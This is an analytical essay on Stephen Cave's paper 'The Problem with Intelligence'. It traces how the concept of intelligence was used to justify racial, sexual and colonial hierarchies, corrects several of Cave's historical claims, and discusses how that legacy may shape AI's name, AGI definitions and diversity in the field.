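# Stephen Cave's "The Problem with Intelligence" and the value-laden history of AI

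## What does Stephen Cave's paper argue?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines whose behaviour people would call intelligent if a human behaved that way. This definition goes back to the 1955 proposal in which John McCarthy and colleagues named the field. "Intelligence" was already an everyday word with a history, and in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), Stephen Cave describes that history and asks how it might still affect how people think about AI. Cave argues that some groups long justified their rule over others by claiming to be more intelligent, and that people still carry this habit of thought into their hopes and fears about intelligent machines. Cave presented the seven-page paper in New York in February 2020 at AIES, an academic conference on AI, ethics and society.

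According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Stephen Cave* page, Cave earned a doctorate in philosophy at Cambridge and then spent nearly a decade as a policy adviser and diplomat in the British Foreign Office. Since 2016 he has helped lead Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the ethics and impact of AI. He is now the centre's Academic Director and Co-Director of the institute.

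### From the 2017 essay to the 2020 paper

The argument went through several versions. *Intelligence* (Cave, 2017), an essay for the online magazine Aeon, began with the 11-Plus, an IQ test that English children sat at the age of 11. The result decided whether a child went to a grammar school and perhaps on to university, to a technical school, or to a secondary modern and low-status manual work. Cave concluded that judgments of intelligence have always both described people's minds and determined what they may do and, at worst, what others may do to them. The essay then covered Plato, Aristotle, Descartes, Kant, colonialism and Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who coined "eugenics" for improving human stock by controlling who has children. It discussed AI at the beginning and the end, and the only effect Cave proposed this history had on AI was to make people fear it. Cave wrote that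 people who believe the top places in society should go to the cleverest should expect cleverer machines to send them to the bottom.

Cave's 2019 slides, *Intelligence as Ideology*, which share their title with a talk he gave in Cambridge that June, list four widespread beliefs: that intelligence is a single general capacity, that tests can measure it, that it is an important and perhaps the most important determinant of a person's potential, and that measurements of it should therefore decide people's lot in life. A psychologist could accept the first three on the evidence and still reject the fourth, which is a claim about what people deserve. The slides end with two further effects on AI: the ideology favours privileged white Western men, and it misdirects concern towards superintelligence or the jobs of professionals. Parrish and McNeil (2019), in *Stephen Cave contemplates "Intelligence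 as Ideology"*, reported that Cave told the June audience he thought the harm fell disproportionately on people whom society had already marginalised.

*Intelligence as Ideology* (2019), Science of Intelligence's abstract for a talk in Berlin that November, lists three effects of the value-laden history of intelligence. It gives the most confident version of the thesis, that this history "is distorting the current debate" about AI. "The Problem with Intelligence" (2020) lists five effects but claims only that the legacy "might be interacting" with the debate.

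Cave also makes a narrower historical claim in the paper than in the essay. In the essay, he traces the idea that the clever should rule from Plato to the policies of Theresa May, and says nobody has managed to stop it in two thousand years. In the paper, he calls Aristotle's version of the idea "far from predominant" for most of that time, because Christian Europe prized piety above mental ability and justified its kings by divine or inherited right. He dates the revival to the seventeenth century. Cave makes this large concession in a few lines. It limits his evidence to roughly four centuries of related ideas and little more than one century of common use of the word "intelligence", which English writers seldom used before the late 1800s.

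### Thick concepts and the matrix of domination

Much writing about AI asks what intelligence is, and Cave cites a collection of definitions by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. He asks instead "what the concept of intelligence has historically been used for". The answers to the two questions may have little to do with each other. A historian can explain how belief in noble blood helped the families who claimed to have it without taking any view on genetics. Similarly, a mental test might measure something real and still serve an unjust purpose.

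Cave borrows his analysis from moral philosophy. A concept is value-laden if its use carries judgements about what is good, worthy or permitted, as well as describing something. Philosophers call a concept that does both a thick concept. Someone who calls a man "cruel", for example, reports that he makes others suffer and does not mind, and also condemns him for it. "Tall" only describes, and "wrong" condemns without giving much idea of what the person did. Cave holds that "intelligent" is a thick concept like "cruel", except that it is used to praise.

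Cave's argument depends on the claim that the evaluation in "intelligent" has included a judgement about rank, about who may rule, who may keep their land and who may have children. Praise alone does not make a concept political. "Graceful" is also a thick concept, but people have rarely treated a woman's grace as a reason she should govern. Cave draws on the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, whose book *Black Feminist Thought* describes a "matrix of domination", the interlocking institutions, ideas and everyday practices that keep some groups above others in a social ranking. Cave calls such a ranking a dominance hierarchy.

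Collins divides the matrix into four domains of power: structural, disciplinary, hegemonic and interpersonal. The 11-Plus can illustrate all four. The three kinds of school were structural, and the supervised exam that sorted children into them was disciplinary. A teacher who expected little of a poor child exercised interpersonal power. The belief that the results simply revealed each child's natural ability was hegemonic, Collins's word for ideas that make a ranking look "natural, normal, and inevitable". Cave considers intelligence a hegemonic idea. People who accept such an idea need little forcing, because they don't think anyone created the ranking.

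In the 2017 essay, Cave relied on the philosopher Val Plumwood, who argued that Western thought links pairs such as reason and emotion, male and female, and human and animal, and treats one member of each pair as the master. Collins gives him a way to connect such ideas to schools, armies and immigration offices.

### Why it matters that intelligence comes in degrees

The word "intelligence" is fairly new, so Cave treats an older concept as related to it if the concept refers to higher cognitive faculties and to something that comes in degrees. Aristotle's "reason" qualifies because he thought that men in general had more of it than women, and that men who worked with their minds had more than men who worked with their bodies. "Mind" does not qualify when a writer assumes that every human being has one, wholly and equally.

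The second condition matters because people cannot be ranked by a faculty that everyone has equally. Once people think the faculty varies, they can rank each other by it, and someone can propose that those with more should have authority over those with less. Cave says more about this in *The Mythology of AI with Stephen Cave*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot about a later book on AI's origin myths that he wrote with Kanta Dihal. He says there that Hobbes, Locke and Kant wrote as if everybody had the faculty of reason and some people chose to exercise it more than others. But people assumed from the start that intelligence varied.

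That does not fit well with the 2017 essay, in which Cave wrote that Kant reached essentially the same conclusion as Aristotle, that there are natural masters and natural slaves. Both readings have some merit. People can be excluded for lacking a faculty even if that faculty does not come in degrees. Kant divided the world into persons, who have reason, and things, which do not, so anyone who denied that some group of humans had reason could class them as things. Ranking everyone, as intelligence testing later did, does require degrees. Neither Kant nor Descartes appears in the 2020 paper.

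### The argument step by step

The paper's reasoning has this shape:

1. People have used the concept of intelligence, and concepts related to it, to justify dominance hierarchies, including patriarchy, colonial rule and rankings of races.
2. That history, with its biases, still informs what people believe.
3. It may therefore affect AI in five ways:
   - Some claims about AI perpetuate the "fetishization of intelligence", Cave's phrase for treating intelligence as the supreme human quality and the source of all achievement.
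   - The same attitude helps to keep women and Black people out of the technology industry.
   - Hopes that AI will solve problems such as climate change repeat an old idea of technology as the mastery of nature.
   - Because people associate intelligence with the professional class, they worry about AI replacing lawyers more than about its effects on the poor and marginalised.
   - Because people equate intelligence with dominance, they fear that superintelligent machines will dominate them.

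Cave argues for the first step, citing historians, and says outright that the second is an assumption. He offers the five effects as suggestions, only some of which are supported by studies.

The fear of superintelligence is a fear of machines that far exceed human ability across most or all intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with roughly human breadth of ability, unlike a program that only plays chess or Go, though definitions differ on how broad and how capable it would have to be. Existential risk from AI is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Psychologists use "general intelligence" in a different sense, to mean a single factor that they infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

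### The assumption that the legacy persists

If the second step is false, the first describes only the past, and each of the five effects needs another explanation. Cave devotes one paragraph to the second step. He notes that people in some circles still openly rank races and sexes by intelligence, and that such rankings were especially stark in the United States, the home of Silicon Valley. Where people don't do this openly, he appeals to implicit bias, meaning associations that people make automatically and might sincerely reject if asked. He writes that researchers have found associations between racial groups and degrees of intelligence in people ranging from American college students to Dutch teachers.

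He cites three studies for this, on different subjects. David Amodio and Patricia Devine (2006) argued that implicit racial bias has two independent parts: stereotyping, such as linking a group with a lack of intelligence, and evaluation, which is closer to liking or disliking the group. Linda van den Bergh and colleagues (2010) studied how Dutch teachers' prejudiced attitudes relate to their expectations and to the achievement gap between ethnic groups. By Amodio and Devine's distinction, a measure of prejudice doesn't necessarily measure beliefs about intelligence. Ndidi Okeke and colleagues (2009) studied academic stereotypes among African American young people themselves.

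Together, these findings are reasonable evidence that ideas linking race to intelligence still circulate, but weaker evidence that those ideas descend from the history Cave describes. A student could pick them up from today's unequal schools and workplaces, without any influence from Aristotle or Galton. The participants were also students and teachers, so the findings don't directly show what people who build AI or argue about it believe.

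A bigger difficulty is that the five effects depend on different parts of the legacy. The claim about who gets into the technology industry depends on people still associating intelligence with white men, which research on implicit bias directly addresses. The claim about jobs depends on a link between intelligence and social class, and the claim about climate change on a link between intelligence and the conquest of nature. The claim about superintelligence requires something stronger, that people still feel at some level that superior minds are born to rule. A teacher can expect too little of minority pupils without feeling this. Cave's evidence for the second step therefore gives decent support to one of the five effects, and the other four need evidence of their own.

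Cave is not entirely consistent about this step. He calls it an assumption, but then discusses research on women and African Americans in fields such as computer science and says the studies show that "the underlying ideology persists". The studies show at most that one strand of that ideology persists.

Some of what Cave describes would still be true if the assumption were false. Technology companies would still employ few women in technical jobs, and newspapers would still run articles about unemployed lawyers, but the history of intelligence would no longer explain why.

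### The limits Cave sets

Cave takes no position on the science of general intelligence. He writes that the uses some people made of the concept do "not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise", so a reader who thinks that IQ tests measure something real can accept the whole paper. He wants people to examine the concept of intelligence before they rely on it, but he does not want them to give up the word, a proposal he calls quixotic. He also grants that other ideas, such as the contrast between the civilised and the savage, served the same hierarchies. Cave returned to the need to examine the concept in *Intelligence and the future of artificial intelligence* (Cave and Cammers-Goodwin, 2024), a published conversation in which he spoke of the need to "contextualize and problematize" intelligence.

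Cave presents the links to AI as "lines of enquiry" and expects that there are others. In the first sentence of the abstract, however, he states without hedging that the concept of intelligence is value-laden "in ways that impact on the field of AI". Anyone who quotes only that sentence will credit him with a stronger claim than he defends in the body of the paper.

The slides listed the fear of superintelligence among misdirected worries. The paper is more careful, and says only that the history makes the fear "easier to understand", which leaves open whether it is justified. Cave's own view seems to have changed. He wrote an undated review of a book about the singularity, the idea that machines will soon become so intelligent that human history enters a wholly new phase, and it opens with "I used to be a sceptic" (Cave, in *AI vs IQ*).

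## Was intelligence used to justify racial, sexual and colonial rule?

Cave covers about 2,400 years in under three pages and takes most of his history from other scholars, especially Stephen Jay Gould, John Carson, Michael Adas and Philippa Levine. Much of it is accurate, but several details are wrong, and there is good evidence against two of his most striking claims, which concern the origin of the SAT (the American college admissions test) and the American immigration law of 1924.

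### From Plato to the colonial empires

Cave starts with Plato's *Republic*, in which Socrates proposes that philosophers should be kings. In the passage Cave quotes, a ruler must have a good memory and learn quickly, but must also be noble, gracious and a friend of truth, so Plato wanted more than intelligence. Plato also has Socrates argue that women with the right nature should rule alongside men. Cave doesn't mention this, but it shows that people can use the principle of rule by the able to attack a hierarchy as well as to defend one.

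Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that some people are born to rule and others to obey, and that a person who lacks reason is a slave by nature. Athenians already kept slaves and gave husbands authority over wives, so he was defending existing arrangements. Cave reads him as putting people on a scale from less reason to more. But later in the same book Aristotle says that a slave has no power of deliberation at all, while a woman has it "without authority", which sounds more like a difference of standing than of amount.

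Cave thinks Aristotle's argument became useful to two groups in the seventeenth century, after a long period in which piety and birth had counted for more. Republicans wanted to replace hereditary rulers with talented ones, and Europeans wanted to justify conquering other continents. But the people he quotes lived later. Thomas Jefferson praised a "natural aristocracy" of "virtue and talents" in 1813, and Rudyard Kipling called colonised peoples "Half-devil and half-child" in 1899. The debate at Valladolid in 1550 is an earlier and better example. The Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda defended the conquest of the Americas there by arguing that the inhabitants were Aristotle's natural slaves, and the friar Bartolomé de las Casas argued against him.

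Cave relies on Adas's *Machines as the Measure of Men* (1989) for the height of European empire. European weapons and ships made conquest possible, and Europeans then cited their technology as proof that they deserved to rule. Adas quotes the Victorian cleric Frederic Farrar, who dismissed "primitive peoples" as having added nothing to the world's knowledge, arts or manufactures. But Adas focuses mainly on machines as the measure of a people and treats race as a subordinate theme. Cave's argument also needs Europeans to have inferred from their better machines that they had better minds. Many Victorians did infer this, though colonial rule could be justified without it. In The Good Robot podcast, Cave himself discusses conquest mainly in terms of "artificiality", saying that colonists claimed land because they would plough it properly and bring Christianity and "the arts", an old term for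 technology. Intelligence becomes important in this later account only with Charles Darwin and his cousin Francis Galton.

### Skulls, eminent families and mental age

Cave writes that the attempt to rank people by skull size had "collapsed under the weight of the facts" by the mid-nineteenth century, and that this prepared the ground for Galton. That date is too early, because Paul Broca, the most famous skull measurer of the century, founded the Anthropological Society of Paris in 1859 and kept working until he died in 1880. Gould, whom Cave cites for the collapse, devotes a chapter to Broca. Galton and the American psychologist James McKeen Cattell still included head size among their measures of ability, as Mülberger notes in *Biographies of a Scientific Subject* (2020), a survey of how historians have written about intelligence tests.

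The later date helps Cave's case about women, for which his main historical evidence is Aristotle. Broca thought women's smaller brains partly reflected lower intelligence. In 1879 Gustave Le Bon used measurements like Broca's to argue against giving girls the same education as boys.

In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Galton used a man's reputation as a sign of his natural ability, without testing anyone. He counted how many eminent relatives eminent men had and concluded that ability ran in families, though money and connections run in families too. He also included a chapter on "the comparative worth of different races". He based his policy of eugenics on these conclusions.

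David Brydan, a historian at King's College London, supports Cave's account of this period in *Smart* (2026). He says in Moore's interview *A History of Intelligence with David Brydan* that older words such as "talent" and "wit" also covered character, temperament or spirituality. By the end of the nineteenth century, "intelligence" meant a single measurable quality that some people and groups had more of than others and that supposedly drove the progress of civilisation. Brydan differs slightly from Cave on the order of events. Cave says the word became common as part of eugenics and related ideologies, whereas Brydan says the idea had been gaining popularity for decades before Galton studied it.

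In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon published a set of 30 tasks to identify schoolchildren who needed special classes. A child might have to define "fork" or say how a poppy resembles blood. Mülberger explains that mental age came with the 1908 revision, in which Binet assigned each task to the age at which at least 75% of children passed it. A nine-year-old who managed only the seven-year-olds' tasks had a mental age of seven. William Stern later divided mental age by actual age to produce the intelligence quotient, or IQ. Cave says that the 1905 test introduced mental age and was not meant for fine rankings until Americans adopted it, but Binet's own 1908 scale could already rank children.

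Cave is right about what happened in the United States. Lewis Terman, who published the Stanford-Binet test in 1916, predicted that researchers would find "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". Owen, in *Inventing The SAT* (1984), quotes Terman's hope that testing would put tens of thousands of "high-grade defectives" under supervision and curtail their reproduction. Owen also quotes Henry Goddard, who brought Binet's test to America. In a 1919 talk at Princeton, Goddard said it was absurd to demand for a workman the kind of home that a Princeton student enjoyed, and asked how there could be "social equality with this wide range of mental capacity".

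Cave calls Terman "deeply sexist", but Terman reported in 1916 that girls scored slightly higher than boys until about age 13, and he suggested that women might be rare among the eminent for reasons unrelated to their intelligence.

### The army tests and Carl Brigham

During the First World War, psychologists including Terman and Goddard tested about 1.75 million American recruits. Men who read English well took a written test, the Army Alpha, and the others took the Army Beta, which used pictures and symbols. Cave says in the podcast that the tests were meant to show who was fit to serve and who to be an officer. In practice they had very little influence. Warne, Burton and colleagues (2019), in *Stephen Jay Gould’s Analysis of the Army Beta Test*, found in the army's reports that some officers ignored the scores completely. The army discharged 0.5% of the men tested, and never discharged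 anyone on a test score alone.

The scores had more influence after the war. Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had helped with the testing, used them in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923). He ranked "Nordic" people at the top, Black Americans at the bottom, and southern and eastern Europeans in the lower half. He wanted to tighten immigration laws and stop "defective strains" from breeding.

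Cave says that Brigham recanted "later in life", but he did so only seven years after publishing his study. In a 1930 article, Brigham wrote that the study "with its entire hypothetical superstructure of racial differences collapses completely". Owen, a fierce critic of the SAT, points out that the article deals with the study in two sentences, does not mention Black Americans, and rejects only comparisons made with "existing tests". Saretzky (1982), in *Carl Campbell Brigham, The Native Intelligence Hypothesis, and the Scholastic Aptitude Test*, is more generous, and reports that from 1930 Brigham said heredity had little to do with the average scores of ethnic groups.

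Brigham also led the creation of the SAT, first given in 1926. Cave claims, without giving a source, that Brigham's purpose was to keep the Ivy League universities mostly white as immigration increased. Saretzky doubts that anyone developed the SAT as an instrument of prejudice, because elite colleges already used quotas to exclude people. He adds that at least one promoter of an earlier test hoped to use such tests to reject applicants from minorities. Saretzky was writing for the Educational Testing Service, which produces the SAT, so one might discount his view. But Owen, who thought Brigham had built his career on racism, also calls the claim "quite misleading". In his account, Brigham and the College Board wanted to rank the young men they considered mainstream Americans. They took everyone else's exclusion for granted, and did not see Black people, recent immigrants or women as a threat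 to the Ivy League. Cave should drop the claim, although Owen's account is hardly more favourable to the universities.

### Did the tests shape the 1924 immigration law?

In *An American Dilemma* (1944), Gunnar Myrdal describes how the new quotas worked. A 1921 law had limited immigration from each country to 3% of the number of people born there who were living in the United States in 1910. The 1924 law cut this to 2% and used the figures for 1890, before most of the Italians, Poles and Russian Jews had arrived.

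Cave says that Brigham's work "contributed to" these stricter laws. The psychologist Leon Kamin and then Gould had made stronger claims. Gould wrote that the debates in Congress "frequently invoked" the army data, in a passage reprinted in New Learning Online's *Yerkes' Army Intelligence Tests*. In 1983 Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein checked the record. They found, as quoted in a 2011 Econlib post by the economist Bryan Caplan, that the law does not mention intelligence testing and that the subject came up once in more than 600 pages of floor debate, when speakers criticised it and nobody defended it. Test results appeared briefly in committee hearings, where members mostly ignored or criticised them. Congress did not call Terman, Goddard or Robert Yerkes, who ran the army programme, to testify.

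Herrnstein had an interest in clearing the testers. He later co-wrote *The Bell Curve* (1994), which argued that immigration policy should give more weight to competence and less to family ties. But Owen, who had no such interest, found the 1983 article persuasive on this point. Mülberger also says Gould's claim is "simply wrong", though she allows that test results may have strengthened racist attitudes in the public debate.

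More recently, Daniel Okrent argued in *The Guarded Gate* that eugenics as a whole was the main motive for the law, according to Mosaic's *The “Scientific” Ideas That Closed America’s Doors to Jewish Immigrants* (2019). Okrent told the World Socialist Web Site (2024) that the eugenicist Harry Laughlin testified to the House committee, and that American consuls in Europe sent home reports calling would-be migrants inferior. He also described a coalition that ran from the Ku Klux Klan to trade unions, and a widespread fear of Bolsheviks. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge was already talking about "ethnic inferiority" in 1913, four years before the army tested anyone. A belief in racial rank clearly helped to pass the law, but its supporters did not need intelligence tests to believe in it. Owen thinks that Brigham and Congress shared a prejudice, which led Brigham to overlook the flaws in his own method.

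Cave's paper leaves out compulsory sterilisation, which would have been a much better example. In 1927 the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck as "feeble-minded", after staff at a state institution had given her and her mother a version of Binet's test. According to Mülberger, about 70,000 coerced sterilisations followed the ruling.

Cave presents Nazi Germany as an extreme continuation of the same history. Brydan says that the Nazis "weren't that interested in the idea of intelligence", although their euthanasia programme killed hundreds of thousands of people, some of whom had intellectual disabilities. His remark needs some qualification, because "congenital feeble-mindedness" was the most common ground for sterilisation under the Nazi law of 1933, and doctors diagnosed it using a kind of intelligence test. Still, the Nazis based their murderous racial hierarchy mostly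 on other ideas, and did not persecute Jews for a supposed lack of intelligence.

After the war, arguments about race and IQ returned with a 1969 article by the psychologist Arthur Jensen and again with *The Bell Curve*. Brydan thinks politics now resembles the 1920s in this respect, and points to Donald Trump's description of Somalis as "low-IQ people".

### How reliable is Gould?

Cave cites Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) several times and ends his history with a long quotation from it. Critics have found serious errors in the book. Warne and colleagues examined its section on the Army Beta test, which Gould thought had left most of the men confused or terrified. Gould quoted a complaint from Camp Hancock about overcrowded testing rooms and attributed it to the chief tester, but it came from an ordinary commanding officer and was the only unfavourable report of 14 from that camp.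 Gould also wrote that "vast numbers" of men scored zero on parts of the test, but only 4% had a total below 10 out of 118. Warne and colleagues agree with Gould on some points, including that testing conditions were often poor and that one of the psychologists' two books on the programme claimed to measure "innate intelligence".

Researchers still disagree about Gould's best-known case, in which he accused the American skull collector Samuel Morton of skewing measurements to fit his racial views. Jason Lewis and colleagues (2011) argued that Gould himself had distorted the data, Michael Weisberg (2014) defended most of Gould's analysis, and Paul Mitchell (2018) concluded that Morton measured accurately but interpreted the results in a racist way.

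Little of this affects Cave, who does not use Gould's account of Morton or of the Beta. He relies on Gould for the views of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century thinkers, the end of skull measurement and Brigham's recantation, and only the date for skull measurement is wrong. The long quotation is more of a problem, because in it Gould says that people who ranked others by intelligence "invariably" found disadvantaged groups to be innately inferior. The army's own data include an exception, since among white recruits with only a fourth-grade education, immigrants scored slightly higher than men born in America.

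### Egalitarian uses and early critics

People also used intelligence tests to help the poor. In Barcelona in 1908, physicians tested 420 schoolchildren with Binet's scale, and those they classed as "feeble" could go to subsidised summer camps in the countryside. Parents were keen for their children to qualify. Mülberger also describes American missionaries in British India who blamed low scores on malnutrition, malaria and caste discrimination, and used the results to criticise British rule. Harvard used the SAT to find talented students who deserved scholarships, according to a Brookings article. Brydan describes an Italian priest who opened a school for gifted children in Sicily in the 1950s, but adds that people often combined this idealism with elitism.

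Carson argues, in Mülberger's summary, that testing became so popular in America because Americans could use intelligence to reconcile democracy with unequal rewards. That explanation fits both sides of this record. Privileged groups generally scored well, and exceptional people from excluded groups could still advance. Some funders of the tests had opposite aims. Palter explains in *Testing for Race* that white supremacists and immigrant advocacy organisations both funded Stanford's testing of Chinese American and Japanese American children between 1920 and 1935.

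The tests also had prominent critics early on, which makes it harder to say that Americans simply accepted the rankings as natural. The journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the army results in the *New Republic* in the early 1920s. Horace Mann Bond, a Black educator, wrote in 1924 that such tests had often degenerated into "funds for propaganda and encouragement for prejudice", as Facing History's *Challenging Racist Assumptions* records. Bond showed that Black recruits from some northern states outscored white recruits from some southern ones.

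### Is this one continuous history?

When Cave discusses the fear of superintelligence, he says that people have used intelligence to legitimate hierarchies "since ancient Greece". This is consistent with his concession about the two thousand years after Aristotle only if he means that the argument has been available since then and people have occasionally revived it. Sepúlveda revived it in 1550, as did the pro-slavery writer George Fitzhugh in Virginia in the 1850s.

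Cave offers no evidence that the intelligence testers Galton, Terman and Brigham got their ideas from Aristotle. Darwin inspired Galton, and in the podcast Cave calls the publication of *On the Origin of Species* in 1859 the "crucial moment", because Darwin drew attention to small inherited differences between individuals. That is a much more plausible starting point for the modern concept of intelligence than Aristotle.

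Cave's history is most secure for the period from about 1860 to 1930. Galton, Goddard, Terman and Brigham ranked races or classes by mental ability, and said in print who should have fewer children, live in worse houses or stay out of the country. American states sterilised people partly because of their test scores. It is well established that European colonisers claimed to have superior minds, but less clear that this claim did more to justify their rule than Christianity or technology did. There is less evidence that intelligence was used to justify men's rule over women, and the best of it comes from the skull measurers, whom Cave dismisses too early.

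## Does that history still affect AI research, hopes for AI and fears about jobs?

The history of mental testing and empire could affect AI only through some link between the two fields. The link Cave has discussed most is the name "artificial intelligence". AI researchers have also borrowed definitions and tests from psychologists, which is easier to document than the name's influence.

### The choice of name

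Cave gives his fullest account of the name "artificial intelligence" in his book with Dihal on AI's origin myths, from Cambridge University Press. On The Good Robot, he explains that McCarthy could have called the field cybernetics, automata studies or several other things. By 1955 many Americans thought the most intelligent people should go to the elite universities and run the companies, so McCarthy was "plugging into a term that was incredibly fashionable at the time". Cave thinks the name stuck because it drew on an older mythology of immense power.

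McCarthy gave different reasons. He later wrote that he wanted to escape association with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, and to avoid having to either accept its founder, Norbert Wiener, "as a guru" or argue with him. In a televised debate in 1973, he added that he and Claude Shannon had once collected papers under the title *Automata Studies* because Shannon found "artificial intelligence" too flashy. Most of the contributors wrote about automata instead of the subject McCarthy cared about. When he needed money for a summer project in 1956, he decided to name his goal openly. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026), a prominent critic of the AI industry, similarly says that the name was a marketing term from the start, which tied together assorted research problems and appealed to a funder.

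These accounts are compatible with Cave's, since a name that appeals to funders must have some prestige, and Shannon evidently thought this one had too much. But McCarthy mentioned intelligence tests in neither explanation, and the word was already used for machines. Alan Turing had written a report called *Intelligent Machinery* in 1948. Cave may be right about why the public liked the name, but there is little evidence that McCarthy chose it for that reason. AI may also have other intellectual roots. In *Animo nullius*, Penn traces parts of the field's theory to capitalism and describes early American theorists who benefited from corporate and military money after the war.

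### Borrowed definitions and tests

In the 1960s Thomas Evans, a student at MIT, wrote a program that solved geometric analogies like those on intelligence tests, where the task is to choose which of five figures relates to figure C as figure B relates to figure A. In March 2023 Microsoft researchers borrowed something more controversial, a definition of intelligence, for *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, their long paper about OpenAI's GPT-4. The definition came from *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, an editorial that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson wrote and 51 other researchers signed. The Wall Street Journal published it in 1994, during the argument over *The Bell Curve*. Bjarnason (2023), in *Linda Gottfredson*, drew attention to the source by linking to a page about her from the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks hate groups.

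The editorial defines intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. It also says that tests measure this capability well and that racial groups differ in their average scores, but that there is no definitive answer as to why. The Microsoft researchers used only the definition, because they wanted a list of abilities to test in GPT-4, and that list doesn't rank people. Their paper therefore connects AI directly to the tradition Cave describes, but through the science of general intelligence, a part of that tradition on which he takes no position.

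*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks and several dozen co-authors, borrows much more from psychology. It sets the standard for AGI as "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", divides intelligence into ten domains, such as memory and perception, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human abilities. Raymond Cattell, the first psychologist in the theory's name, was a eugenicist who warned in the 1930s that less intelligent people were having too many children.

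Cattell's politics don't show that the ten domains are wrong. Choosing a well-educated adult as the standard is more interesting, because it measures general ability against educated people, as Cave would expect. A farmer or midwife with little schooling might score poorly. But the choice also has an ordinary explanation, since AI companies mostly sell their models to office workers.

One can also reject these borrowings without looking at their history. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that no single scale can capture general intelligence without arbitrary choices, and that a machine's high score on an IQ test doesn't justify assuming it has broad abilities.

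### Is civilisation a product of intelligence?

Cave's charge that people in AI fetishise intelligence rests mainly on one sentence. In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark directs, repeated the claim, and about 8,000 people signed it.

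Cave replies that for most of the last two thousand years people would have thought this plainly false. Eighteenth-century writers put industriousness and frugality first. He also quotes the psychologist Ian Deary, who says that intelligence tests don't measure creativity, wisdom, leadership or altruism. Cave concludes that the sentence can be true only if "intelligence" covers every human talent.

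Cave is right that the sentence is careless, since civilisation also needed patience, cooperation and hard labour. But the four scientists were probably comparing humans with other animals. Chimpanzees have no hospitals, and it is reasonable to attribute that partly to their intelligence. It doesn't follow that cleverer humans contribute more than others or deserve more, and the article doesn't suggest it. Cave's own evidence also makes it harder to trace the 2014 sentence back to eugenics. He notes that even Galton, who founded eugenics, thought achievement required zeal and hard work as well as ability, so the sentence goes further than Galton did.

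People in AI still talk this way, though some qualify it. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that Bender quotes as typical of the industry. He also discussed at length what limits the value of extra intelligence, including slow experiments, missing data and human institutions. This suggests that he does not think intelligence is the source of all achievement.

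Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) draw on a different part of Cave's paper in *Unsocial Intelligence*. They cite him, among others, for the view that anyone who defines or measures a thick concept builds values into the definition, and then look for those values in definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out unpaid care. The entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed testing whether a machine could turn $100,000 into $1 million. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether it could walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. A different sort of machine would pass each test, and no experiment could show which test is right.

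They also criticise researchers who look for a general factor in machines, like the one psychologists infer from human test scores. The statistical method can show that a single common cause would explain why scores rise and fall together, but it can't rule out other causes that would produce the same pattern.

These choices can affect how a lot of money is spent. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said the money would help it build AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of AGI worsens six traps, including "Presuming Value-Neutrality", and ask researchers to set more specific goals.

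This is a good argument, and probably the most useful thing anyone has built on Cave's paper. However, it depends very little on his history, because OpenAI's definition would favour paid work even if Galton had never lived. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also want people to state the values in a definition and argue about them, and don't regard having such values as a flaw.

The American government has since put the word to odd political use. An executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* Under the order the term covers all AI, however modest, so it remains flattering but is much less descriptive. President Trump, who signed the order and made the remark about "low-IQ" Somalis, uses the language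 of intelligence both to glorify machines and to rank nationalities.

### Brilliance and who works in AI

Of Cave's claims, the one about diversity has the best evidence, most of it from *Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines* (2015), a study by Sarah-Jane Leslie and colleagues. They asked 1,820 American academics in 30 fields whether success in their subject required a special aptitude that nobody can teach. The more strongly a field's members agreed, the fewer women earned PhDs in it (a correlation of about -0.6). The pattern was similar for African Americans. Differences in working hours or in how selective the fields were did not explain the result for women.

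The economists Donna Ginther and Shulamit Kahn disputed this in the same journal. They found that beliefs about brilliance no longer predicted women's share once they controlled for math and verbal test scores. Two of the original researchers, Andrei Cimpian and Leslie, replied that the variables in that analysis overlapped too much to separate their effects, and that beliefs about brilliance still mattered in analyses without this problem. The dispute is hard to settle this way because there are only 30 fields to compare.

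A later experiment with children provides evidence that the stereotype exists. Lin Bian, Leslie and Cimpian reported in 2017 that girls and boys aged five were equally likely to pick someone of their own sex as "really, really smart". Girls aged six and seven were less likely to do so, and they were also less interested in a game described as for very smart children.

As evidence about the workplace, Cave cites *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations* (2010) by Emilio Castilla and Stephen Benard. They ran three experiments in which 445 people with managerial experience recommended bonuses, promotions and dismissals for invented employees. Participants who read that the company valued merit above all gave a man a larger bonus than an equally good woman. Cave thinks this could happen in Silicon Valley, where people like to believe that only the quality of the code counts. That is plausible,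 but the participants' decisions were hypothetical, and the experiments were about merit in general, not intelligence.

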